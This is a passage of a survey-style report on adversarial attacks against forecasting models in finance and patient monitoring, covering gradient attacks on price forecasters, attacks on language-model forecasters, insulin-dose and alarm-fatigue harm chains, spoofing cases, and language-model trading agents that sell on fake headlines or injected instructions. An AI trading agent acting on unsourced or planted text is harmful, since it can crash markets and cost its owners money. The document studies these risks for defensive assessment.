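where m is the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, t is +1 for an upward attack and −1 for a downward one, and c and d are constants. The loss grows quickly when the slope points the wrong way. Another version used the slope of the best-fitting line through the whole forecast.

With changes of up to 2% of a stock's median price, the upward attack doubled the forecast's average slope from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, and the downward attack made it almost flat. With a limit of 0.5%, the upward attack still raised the slope by about 30%. The upward attack raised the forecast's average error only from $2.15 to $2.26, while an ordinary attack designed to maximise error raised it to $3.38. A firm that monitors only the size of its forecast errors could therefore miss an attack that doubles the predicted trend.

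Luszczynski also trained a small network to tell altered price histories from real ones. On an even mix of the two, it was right 52% of the time for one version of the attack and 56% for the other, little better than chance. But it was right 93% of the time on histories from a generator trained to produce realistic false data. The generator kept producing one pattern, an early rise followed by a steep drop, after which N-HiTS forecast a rebound. As in the order-book experiment, an automated search had found the model's tendency to forecast price reversals.

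The attack gives each day a single false price, which avoids conflicting windows. But it needs the model's gradients and works on 300 days of prices at once, so a change to an early price depends on prices from months later. A 2% error in a daily closing price would also be easy to find, since closing prices are public.

### Large pretrained forecasters

Time-series foundation models can forecast data they have never trained on, so a firm might download one instead of building its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested attacks on six of these models with data such as electricity use, road traffic and sales, but not market prices.

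Projected gradient descent raised the error of Google's TimesFM to between 16 and 50 times its normal level, depending on the dataset, but the error of UniTS, which had trained on several kinds of task, rose by only 6% to 146%. A third model, TimeMoE, seemed to resist the gradient attack, but a simpler attack that only queried the model did more damage on all eight datasets. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should do at least as well as one without it, so this is probably another case of gradient masking.

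The most dramatic results are hard to apply because the attacks were allowed such large changes. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so taken literally, the size of the limit relative to the price would depend on whether the price was recorded in dollars or cents. Even if the researchers rescaled each series first, the attacker could move points by a quarter to a whole standard deviation, while the seizure-detector attack described earlier needed only a twentieth.

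The forecasts were most sensitive to the latest points in the input. This matters for live trading because those are the only points an attacker on a live feed can still change, and the trader has had the least time to check them.

General-purpose language models can also forecast a series if they receive it as text and continue it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked several such systems without access to their parameters or to future values. Their attack is therefore more realistic than most attacks on forecasters, although the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. It sends the model the original series and a slightly altered copy, then compares the two forecasts to estimate which direction of change brings the output closer to random noise.

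The attack's effects were often small. On one set of electricity data, changes of 2% of the average value raised GPT-4's squared error by 17%, compared with 7% for random noise of the same strength. The increase was only about 1% for a version built on Mistral, an open model, and random noise did more damage than the attack to one of the other systems. The tests also included daily exchange rates for eight currencies, where a 2% change is large because a major currency typically moves by about half a percent in a day.

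Su and colleagues, whose method allows only one false value per moment, also found modest effects. They let the attacker change every value by up to 10%. With full knowledge of the model, the attack raised the average squared error by 11%, 26% and 10% on three datasets. Against models it had not been designed for, the increases were 6%, 8% and 2%. When they made older attacks follow the same rule, by choosing one of the conflicting values at random, the best of them raised the error by 3% to 8% with full knowledge of the model.

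Even this stricter attack needs future data, because it compares the forecasts from all the overlapping windows with the actual values. With the paper's window lengths, the attacker must know values up to 191 steps ahead. The datasets cover electricity and road traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on prices.

### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, other traders act as they did on the original day, whatever orders the attacker adds to the book. In a real market, they might cancel their orders, change their prices or trade with the attacker. Nehemya and colleagues argue that the book can change completely before an attacker's orders arrive, so the order attack would work only on stocks with little trading. Goldblum and colleagues found that such stocks were harder to attack, at least when the shares were expensive. If both are right, the attack works best in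 simulation on busy, cheap stocks like Ford, where it would be hardest to carry out, though neither group tested this in a real market.

The replay also simplifies the risk that the attacker's orders execute. It fills all of the attacker's orders at a price as soon as anyone trades at that price, while a real exchange usually fills the oldest orders first. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an attack at under $1, excluding fees. That average combines gains and losses, and assumes that prices are equally likely to move for or against the attacker. But a trader who accepts one of these orders may know something the attacker doesn't, which would make losses more common than gains.

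A simulator in which other traders react can introduce weaknesses of its own. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023), a trading program practised against a neural network that generates other traders' orders. The network sets the price of each new sell order relative to the cheapest one on offer. A single cheaper order from the program therefore pulled down the prices of all the sell orders that followed, and the program could profit from the fall. Real traders would be unlikely to follow one small order so closely, so an attack that works in a simulator like this may exploit a flaw in the simulator rather than in the trading model.

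The published tests could understate the risk because of what they omit. Many trading models read the rows of the order book directly, and *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021) argues that most deep-learning models of this kind are vulnerable because they process the rows incorrectly. The rows run from the best price to the worst. If someone adds one share at a new price near the top, every row below it moves down by one, so a tiny order changes the input substantially. The attack by Goldblum and colleagues could not exploit this, because it added shares only at existing prices and the models it targeted read only an average.

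An attacker may also be able to influence a trading model without manipulating prices. Trading agents built on language models read news as well as market data, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports tests of such agents with invented news items. False information influenced the agents far more than hidden instructions did. The models were among the cheapest available, and most of the tests labeled the false item as adversarial, so the results may not apply to stronger models or realistic news feeds. But a firm that tests only its price inputs would miss attacks made through news.

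None of these experiments attacked a trading firm's live system. Researchers tested substitute models that they built or downloaded, and firms rarely publish the real ones. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that private data and systems limit what outsiders can reproduce. A firm has access to its own models and data, including records of how the market responded to its past orders.

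Goldblum and colleagues suggest using their method to test trading models, even where there is no real attacker. Firms normally test a model on past data, which shows only how it behaves in conditions that have already occurred. An attack searches for small changes to those conditions that make the model behave in extreme ways. The search can use later market data, which a real attacker would not have, because the aim is only to test the model. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) extends the approach to networks that hedge options, using altered sets of simulated price paths. A failure in such a test is a reason to examine the model, even if no outsider could place the orders that caused it.

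## From a wrong output to harm to a patient

The experiments described so far measured how often an attack changes a model's output. But an attack harms a patient only if someone alters the signal, the model gives a wrong output, a person or machine acts on it (or fails to act), nobody corrects the mistake in time, and the patient suffers an injury. An assessor can estimate the risk by multiplying the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

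Suppose an attack hides atrial fibrillation from a screening app in 70% of the patients it targets. Half of those patients have no other heart recording in the next year, and a year without treatment raises their risk of a stroke by 2 percentage points. The attack then causes a stroke in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.7% of the patients it targets. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an attack's success rate can be much higher than the rate at which it injures patients.

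The chance that someone will correct a wrong output before it harms the patient needs the most careful estimate. A hospital may know how often its staff catch ordinary faults, but those faults happen at random times. An attacker who wants to injure a patient can wait until the patient is asleep or alone, so the rate for ordinary faults may be too optimistic for an attack.

### How long there is to notice

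The table compares four kinds of system. The times are rough and assume that nobody corrects the mistake.

| System | Most serious wrong output | Time to harm | Who could notice | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening app | Atrial fibrillation labelled normal | Usually months or years | The wearer's doctor; the wearer may feel nothing | Another recording |
| Bedside alarm | No alarm when the heart stops pumping | Minutes | Nurses, other staff, visitors | The patient's pulse and appearance |
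| Clinician's decision aid | Low risk score for a patient who is getting worse | Hours to days | The clinician, before acting on it | An examination or a repeat test |
| Automatic insulin pump | Insulin for someone who doesn't need it | One to several hours | The wearer, or a relative if the wearer is asleep | Symptoms or a finger-prick test |

Patients can die fastest when a bedside alarm is missed, but there are often people nearby who can see that something is wrong. When a screening app wrongly reports a "normal" result, there is far more time to catch the error, but nobody has a reason to check again.

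In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. Under deliberate electromagnetic interference, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. Someone watching that number from another room would think the heart rate was normal, but staff at the bedside could catch the mistake because a real patient in this state would be unconscious and have no pulse.

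A mistake is harder to notice when the patient's condition gives no obvious sign of it. In their survey of 20 authorised devices, Elnawawy and colleagues counted a wrong output as potentially fatal if doctors rely on the device in an emergency and an expert would have no time to check it. One example is a system that monitors a patient's nerves during spinal surgery. They add that trained staff might miss an error even with more time, because measurements vary widely between patients with the same condition, and in an emergency or a rare procedure the doctor may have no earlier readings from that patient for comparison. People who use a device at home usually have no professional watching.

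### A false reading and an insulin dose

An automatic insulin pump can deliver a dose without anyone's approval, and nobody can remove the insulin from the body afterwards. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which presents a design for a more secure insulin system, notes that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days.

Suppose a person's true glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is also their target, but the system receives a reading of 190. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. A simple correction formula gives

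dose = (reported glucose − target) / fall per unit = (190 − 110) / 40 = 2 units

Two units lower glucose by 80 mg/dL, so the expected result is 110 − 80 = 30 mg/dL. With a correct reading, the dose would have been zero. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) uses the standard definition of low glucose, below 70 mg/dL, and notes that a severe low can cause confusion, a seizure, coma or death.

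The formula prescribes enough insulin to remove 80 mg/dL that was never there, so the person ends up 80 mg/dL below target whether one unit lowers their glucose by 20 or by 60. If the target is 110 and the formula makes a full correction, a reading that is 20 mg/dL too high, the limit for the gradient attacks in *ROAST*, would leave them at 90, which is harmless. The error has to exceed 40 before the expected result falls below 70 and counts as low.

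An attack can therefore count as a success without producing a dangerous dose. The glucose experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues counted any forecast above the high-glucose threshold as a success. If the forecast for a fasting patient were 130, the same formula would advise half a unit of insulin, which lowers glucose by 20. A patient at 110 would drop to 90, but one already at 65 would drop to 45. Successful attacks on patients whose glucose was already low are therefore more worrying, although the experiment measured forecasts, not doses.

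These figures come from arithmetic and don't account for how the body responds. Insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, and the liver releases glucose in the meantime. How far a unit of insulin lowers glucose also changes over the day, and a person who feels shaky may eat something. Real pumps also limit the dose, and many systems subtract insulin still active from earlier doses.

Some of the protection depends on the same sensor, though. Namazi and Shakeri describe a commercial dosing program, Control-IQ, that can suspend insulin when it predicts that glucose will be low. If the readings stay falsely high, a program like this may not predict low glucose.

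How long the error lasts matters as much as its size. If a sensor always reads 80 mg/dL too high, the system stops correcting once true glucose reaches 30, because the reading is then 110. If the reading is stuck at 190, the system never detects that the insulin has worked, and only its dose limits keep it from giving more. A single false reading does less damage than either fault, especially if the system gives insulin in small steps.

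A false reading can cause an overdose even though the dose formula contains no learned model. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin system used a deep neural network, partly because an unchecked misprediction could kill the patient. Existing systems used simpler methods, such as linear regression and control formulas. For those products, large false readings are a more immediate concern than the small perturbations designed for neural networks. That could change as developers add neural networks to predict meals and glucose, which Venugopalan and colleagues did in their own system.

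Learned models can also produce bad advice without an attack. When Namazi and Shakeri varied the background insulin in simulations, several forecasting models were wrong more than nine times in ten about whether glucose would go up or down as a result. Dosing systems give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a model trained on their records can learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. Using such a model to choose doses could be dangerous even with perfect sensor readings.

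### Missed atrial fibrillation and alarm fatigue

In atrial fibrillation, blood can pool in the upper chambers of the heart and form clots, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Doctors often prescribe blood thinners to reduce this risk. If a screening app wrongly labels the rhythm normal, the patient may start treatment late or never. The added risk builds up over time, so most people whose app misses the condition for a month will not have a stroke that month.

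One wrong label is rarely enough to cause this harm, because someone who uses a screening app usually makes many recordings, and any of them could reveal the condition. An attacker would have to keep causing wrong labels, which is easier for someone with lasting access to the device or server than for a stranger nearby. But atrial fibrillation can come and go, so some people have only a few recordings that show it, and an attacker would need to change only those.

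The opposite mistake, a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, usually leads to another ECG. If nobody checks the diagnosis, the patient could take blood thinners they don't need, which can cause serious bleeding. A cardiologist who rereads the trace should catch most of these errors, since the smooth attack by Han and colleagues left the true rhythm visible.

False alarms harm patients mainly through their effect on staff. Staff who hear too many may respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarm off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They may then respond late to a real emergency, even though the monitor detected it.

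False alarms can quickly make glucose warnings less useful. Namazi and Shakeri set their forecasters to raise about two false alarms per patient per day. The models then gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5% of lows that began within half an hour of an insulin dose, and 67.6% of other lows. A person who has one such low a day would get roughly 0.7 useful warnings and two false ones, so about one alarm in four would be useful. If an attack added ten false alarms a day, only about one in 19 would be. The model would catch as many lows as before, but the wearer would have much less reason to respond to an alarm.

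If an attack triggers false low-glucose alarms, the wearer or manufacturer could respond by making the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more real lows. An attacker could cause lasting harm this way without hiding any real lows from the monitor.

The attack that raised a seizure detector's false alarms to roughly 240 a day would trigger one about every six minutes. At that rate, staff would probably disconnect the detector or call an engineer within hours. An attack that added only a few alarms a day might continue for weeks because they would look like ordinary errors. None of the attack experiments measured how nurses or patients respond to extra alarms, so the effect on patients is still unknown.

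### When the motive is money

Many organisations earn or save money when a diagnosis changes, while few people have a reason to injure a stranger by altering a heart trace. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) begins with an existing practice in American medical billing. Insurers judge claims with automated fraud detectors, increasingly built on machine learning, and doctors and hospitals shape their claims to get past them.

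Some of this is fraud, such as billing for a more expensive service than the doctor provided, but some is harder to judge. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues cite the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, which advised doctors treating patients with obesity not to bill for metabolic syndrome because the insurer would probably refuse. It advised them to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the combination that gets a better result from the insurer's system.

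They expect the methods to become more technical as insurers ask for more proof and check it more closely. A similar contest could develop over ECGs, though it might start with something simpler than a perturbation, such as a clinic submitting the most alarming 30 seconds of an unaltered day-long recording.

Clinical trials are another possible target, and the article mentions signals directly in this case. If a regulator accepts readings from wearable devices as evidence that a drug works, the company running the trial could alter the readings taken after treatment. This could happen in a trial that uses a model to count episodes of atrial fibrillation. A single false trial result could expose far more people to harm than an attack on one patient's monitor, because doctors might prescribe an ineffective drug for years.

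Patients can get an unnecessary procedure, lose access to treatment or take a drug that doesn't work, even though they are not the target in any of these cases. These errors are also less likely to be corrected than a faulty alarm, because the people best placed to notice them may be making money from them. Other attackers may mean well. The article gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and adds particular phrases to the record so that the insurer's risk model approves it.

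In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, a page accompanying the article, Finlayson (2019) says he doesn't think attacks meant to hurt patients are "particularly likely". He notes that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, yet few seemed motivated to do it. He also says that adversarial attacks are nowhere close to the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He is more worried about problems such as models being used on patients unlike those in their training data, or learning from misleading clues.

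That ranking is sensible for most hospitals. The comparison with pacemakers is less reassuring for a patient whom someone specifically wants to harm, and it has little bearing on fraud, where the motive is already common. But the argument about fraud was partly a prediction. In 2019, Finlayson could not find an insurer or regulator that used image-reading models to approve claims, and the *Science* article reports no sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare up to that point.

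### The record of real events

Researchers and regulators have documented several ways a medical signal or device can go wrong. The four cases below are often relevant to discussions of attacks on patient monitoring, but only one involves reported injuries, and that one was a manufacturing or product fault with no known attacker.

| Case | Was a signal altered? | Was a learned model involved? | Was anyone hurt? |
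|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with cardiac devices, 2013 | Yes, in a laboratory | No | No patients took part |
| Medtronic MiniMed pumps, 2019 | No; the risk was to pump settings | None mentioned | No confirmed reports |
| Contec CMS8000 monitors, 2025 | No reported case, though an intruder could corrupt data | None mentioned | No known injuries or deaths |
| Abbott glucose sensors, 2025–2026 | Readings were too low because of a fault | None mentioned | 860 serious injuries and seven deaths reported |

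Besides the ECG machine, Foo Kune and colleagues tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. In open air, interference from up to one or two metres away could stop the devices from pacing, and it made one defibrillator deliver a shock. The range fell to less than 5 cm when the researchers put the leads in salt water to imitate the body, so the open-air result greatly overstates the danger to someone with an implant. The attack shows that someone can forge a heart signal, but it targeted ordinary sensing circuits and rules, so it doesn't show that a small perturbation can fool a neural network.

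The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* warned that an unauthorised person nearby could connect wirelessly to a pump and change its settings, making it deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. Medtronic could not fix the affected models with an update, and it began a recall in June 2019. AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019), a notice from an association of endocrinologists, reported that the FDA knew of no confirmed harm to patients at that time.

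The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that tracks heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found a hidden function in its software that could let an outsider take control of the monitor (*Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, 2025). The agency warned that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to the vital signs on its screen.

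The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) adds that an intruder might exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. A nurse who doubts a heart rate reading would normally check it against the oxygen or blood pressure reading, but an intruder who controls the monitor could falsify those too. The FDA told staff to look for differences between the displayed readings and the patient's actual condition. It knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the problem. In July 2025, it announced a software patch that removes the monitor's network functions, so staff have to read it at the bedside.

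The Abbott recall shows that wrong readings can do serious harm. Certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave glucose readings that were too low. About 3 million sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025). The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* explains that people who trust these low readings over a long period may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. They would then have too little insulin, whereas the patient in the worked example gets too much. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, though the fault may not have caused all of them.

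Wearers could catch the error with a finger-prick meter, which Abbott told them to use when the sensor's reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. But people buy these sensors largely to avoid finger-prick tests, and a slightly low reading may not seem odd enough to check. A deliberate change of the same size and duration could lead to the same decisions.

None of these warnings, recalls or studies reports a patient harmed by an adversarial perturbation. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) surveyed attacks that inject false signals into sensors and found that researchers had publicly carried them out only in laboratories.

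This record is much better evidence against widespread attacks than against rare ones. The Abbott fault affected enough people to produce a pattern in the injury reports. An attack on one person would produce a single report of a wrong reading, which an investigator could easily blame on a bad sensor. The device may hold no evidence of the attack. CISA found that the hidden function in the Contec monitor could overwrite files without recording which ones it had changed.

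## From a wrong forecast to losses in a market

A trading firm loses money on a wrong forecast only if it acts on the forecast and the price then moves against its position. An attacker who wants to profit also has to collect the money the firm loses, much of which may go to other traders.

### What one firm could lose

Suppose a firm trades on every forecast, and each trade wins or loses the same amount, g. If the model gets the direction right with probability p, the expected gain per trade is

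pg − (1 − p)g = (2p − 1)g

In the price-feed experiment by Nehemya and colleagues, the models were right 66.65% of the time on five high-priced stocks. If a trade gains g when the prediction is right and loses g when it is wrong, the average gain would be 0.33g per trade. With the false pattern added, the models predicted a rise for 91.35% of inputs and a fall for the other 8.65%. The paper doesn't report their accuracy under attack, but the test sets held equal numbers of rises and falls. If all the predicted falls were right, the models also predicted every rise correctly, and their accuracy was 50 + 8.65 = 58.65%. If all the predicted falls were wrong, it was 50 − 8.65 = 41.35%. The expected gain therefore drops from 0.33g to between −0.17g and +0.17g. If two-thirds of the predicted falls were right, as before the attack, accuracy would be about 53% and the expected gain 0.06g.

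So the attack removes most or all of the firm's advantage, but it probably doesn't make the model's trades lose money reliably before trading costs. Those costs can still turn the firm's profit into a loss. Suppose g is 10 cents a share and each trade costs 2 cents a share. Before the attack, the firm makes 1.3 cents a share after costs. At 53% accuracy, it loses 1.4 cents. On a trade of 10,000 shares, a profit of about $130 becomes a loss of about $140.

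A balanced test set also doesn't show the risk of having most bets in the same direction. The unaltered models predicted rises and falls about equally often, so many of the firm's bets would offset each other. Under attack, nine in ten bets are on a rise. If 70% of a day's five-minute periods end lower, a model that always predicts a rise loses an average of 0.4g per trade. The formula also assumes that wins and losses are the same size, but one sharp fall can cost the firm more than it earns from many small gains.

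An attack that controls a model's trades can still make money for the model's owner by luck, because the result depends on how prices then move. *Fake News, Real Crashes* simulated a trading agent built on a language model, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 of credit, over two months of real prices for six stocks. Repeated false signals to buy left the account $1,309 richer on average than without the attack, though most of that gain came from one stock. Repeated false reports of a chief executive's arrest left it $309 poorer. The false buy signals still harmed the owner by making the largest drop in the account's value 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. A single false item changed the result by only $30 to $125, which is small next to ordinary price swings.

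### How an attacker could collect

Nehemya and colleagues assume the attacker wants to profit, but they measured only forecasts. To make money, the attacker might buy shares, trigger a false prediction of a rise, and sell as the victim's purchases push up the price. The profit would depend on how much the victim buys and how strongly the price responds.

An attacker would probably earn little from each small account. *Fake News, Real Crashes* found that each false buying signal made an agent place about $16,000 of orders. It estimates that an order of this size in a thinly traded stock would move the price enough to cost the agent $5 to $20, and that an attacker could earn about $10 per agent, so making $10,000 would require fooling 1,000 agents. The attacker may earn even less, because the extra money the agents pay goes to everyone who sells to them, and the attacker also has trading costs.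 One large fund would be a more attractive target than many small accounts, but the attacker would have to know roughly when and how it trades.

### Spoofing

Spoofing is the closest established crime to the order-book attack by Goldblum and colleagues. A spoofer who wants to sell shares places a small genuine sell order and a much larger fake buy order. Other traders see strong demand and raise their prices, and the spoofer sells at the higher price and cancels the fake order.

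*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) treats spoofing as a trade-off between the gain on the genuine order and the risk that someone accepts the fake one. Suppose a fake order to buy 5,000 shares lets a spoofer sell 100 shares for one cent more each, a gain of $1. If someone accepts the fake order and the spoofer has to resell the 5,000 shares for one cent less each, the spoofer loses $50. Spoofing is then profitable only if this happens less than once in 50 attempts.

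A smaller fake order would reduce that risk, and the orders computed by Goldblum and colleagues made up about 1% of the order book or less. But their experiment measured changes in forecasts, not in trading prices. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing was profitable and harmed the fast traders, but smaller fake orders drew less response from them and earned the spoofer less. To make up for this, a computed attack would have to time and place its orders better than an ordinary spoofer does.

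Real cases show that spoofing can be profitable. In 2015, in the first criminal trial under the 2010 ban on spoofing, a US jury convicted Michael Coscia, whose program placed large futures orders and cancelled them within fractions of a second. He received a three-year prison sentence. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals and US government debt.

These spoofers used large orders and a general idea of how traders react, rather than small changes calculated to exploit a particular model. The same orders could also fool people. These cases are therefore good evidence that attackers can work through the order book, but weak evidence that a subtle perturbation would succeed there.

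### Two day traders and a pricing robot

A Norwegian case is closer to an attack on a specific machine. The Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes two day traders who independently noticed a weakness in an automated system run by the broker Timber Hill. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

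The system offered to buy and sell certain thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. After each purchase, it raised both its buying and selling prices, however few shares the trader had bought. The traders bought a fairly large block, pushed the prices up with several small purchases, and then sold everything back to the system. They also did the reverse, selling a block first, pushing the prices down with small sales, and then buying the shares back.

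An invented example shows why this worked. The system buys at 100 kroner and sells at 101, and each trade moves both prices by half a krone. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes five purchases of ten shares each at prices from 101.50 to 103.50. The system will now buy at 103, so the trader sells the 1,000 shares for a gain of 2,000 kroner, then sells the other 50 at 102.50, their average cost. The small purchases moved the price as much as large ones would have, but tied up little money.

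The charges covered 72 episodes between November 2007 and March 2008. Together the traders made about 399,000 kroner before fees, or roughly 5,500 kroner per episode (about $1,000 at the time). The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

A district court gave the two men suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days in 2010. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two in May 2012. All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the law on market manipulation, but the majority decided, with some doubt, that they fell outside what the law was meant to punish. The majority gave weight to expert evidence that the market accepted such trading, and to the fact that the men had traded openly and on a small scale. They also noted that Timber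 Hill had since corrected the weakness. The two dissenting judges saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price only to profit from it. They added that a manager at another bank had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected that bank's derivatives.

Like black-box attackers, the traders worked out the system's behaviour by watching its responses, then chose inputs that made it misprice shares. They collected their profit easily because the same system bought their shares. But they exploited a simple rule, not a learned model, and every trade was real. The acquittal depended heavily on the facts of the case, so it would be unwise to read it as permission to attack trading models.

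The same judgment cites a European case in which a trader created an artificially low price for one second. The trader bought 4,350 shares at €73 while the price was otherwise about €80, a difference worth roughly €31,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that an artificial price can count as manipulation however briefly it lasts.

### The Flash Crash and false headlines

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. The drop briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). US regulators traced the crash largely to an investor's automated program that sold futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders then bought and resold the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

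The program's input had become misleading, as in an adversarial attack, but there is no evidence that anyone designed the input to fool it. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same futures market. US authorities said his orders that day contributed to the crash, though researchers dispute how much.

False news has caused large losses more directly. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within three minutes. Both hoaxes had real victims, but they used false text that also deceived people, and neither tampered with a price series.

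### A fake headline and 400 trading agents

Language-model agents that read news and place orders could make such hoaxes more damaging, because many agents may respond in the same way at once. Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for these agents. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and none describes both recording a news item's source and checking the item against a second source. Seven designs have published code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

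These ratings show what the papers and code contain, and a firm could add the missing controls before using a design with real money. None of the seven releases could send an order to a broker. The ratings also involve some judgement, since a parallel assessment by a language model differed from the human one on 53% of the individual scores.

To see what could happen without these controls, Wang and Saxena asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in various market conditions. Some prompts included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the prompt included that report, and OpenAI's Luna sold in 77% of those cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

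The researchers then put agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The market also contained value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Fast selling therefore lowers the price more than slow selling. A program that sells 733 shares a second pushes the price down until it is about $9.20 below $100, where the value traders buy shares as fast as the program sells them (733 ÷ 80 ≈ 9.2).

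The table gives the average deepest fall in three situations, with no agents and with 400 agents of each kind.

| Agents | Fake headline | Moderate selling by others | Crash the size of 2010's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in every run with each model. The agents held 120,000 shares in total, as many as the moderate selling program sold over ten minutes. They lowered the price more than the program did because nearly all of them sold within about four minutes. Selling at a constant rate over that time would have lowered the price by only about 6%. The orders presumably bunched together, and the simulated price also reacted more strongly to each sale once it became volatile.

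The DeepSeek agents deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2% to 17.3% without an attacker. They tended to sell when the price had fallen sharply and they were already losing money, which pushed the price lower for the others. The danger depends on which model the agents use, since Luna didn't trade on price changes alone and so added nothing to this crash.

The US trading pause for large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The pause did start in the 2010-sized crash, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

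Selling automatically after a 3% loss, a common safety measure, made price falls much worse. When every agent did this, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. A limit that made the agent stop trading but keep its shares avoided this cascade. A rule that froze new orders after a sudden drop kept the average fall after the headline to 1.1%.

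All the agents held the same stock, and in most tests they shared the same decision cycle. When each had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 did so in 97%. The market was no deeper than the market for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to trade the same stock and react the same way.

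The models' decisions are uncertain too. When the researchers replayed the 2013 White House hoax using Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and usually identified the hoax, but when they replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had probably memorized the event, so tests that reuse famous hoaxes can make a model look safer than it is.

The attacker in this simulation writes text, so the headline runs don't show whether a small change to a price series would fool these agents. The other runs are more relevant to time-series attacks because the agents in them reacted to prices. Someone who pushed the price down by selling real shares could set off the same kind of cascade.

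### Would competition make these attacks unprofitable?

A sceptic could argue that market attacks are hard to profit from. Buying pushes the price up, but selling the same shares pushes it back down, and the attacker pays fees both ways. A firm whose model is easy to exploit will also lose money to ordinary competitors until it fixes or abandons the model.

The first part of this argument depends on how prices respond to trades. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) shows that when a trade's lasting effect on the price doesn't change over time, manipulation is certain to be unprofitable only if that effect is proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise, some series of trades has an expected profit that grows without limit relative to its risk.

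Suppose each purchase of 100 shares raises the price by one cent. A trader makes ten such purchases, so the price rises by ten cents and the trader pays an average of five cents above the starting price. If the effect on price is proportional to trade size, selling all 1,000 shares at once lowers the price by ten cents. The average sale price is also five cents above the starting price, so the trader gains nothing. If the effect instead grows with the square root of trade size, the sale lowers the price by about 3.2 cents. The average sale price is then 8.4 cents above the starting price, for a profit of 3.4 cents a share before fees.

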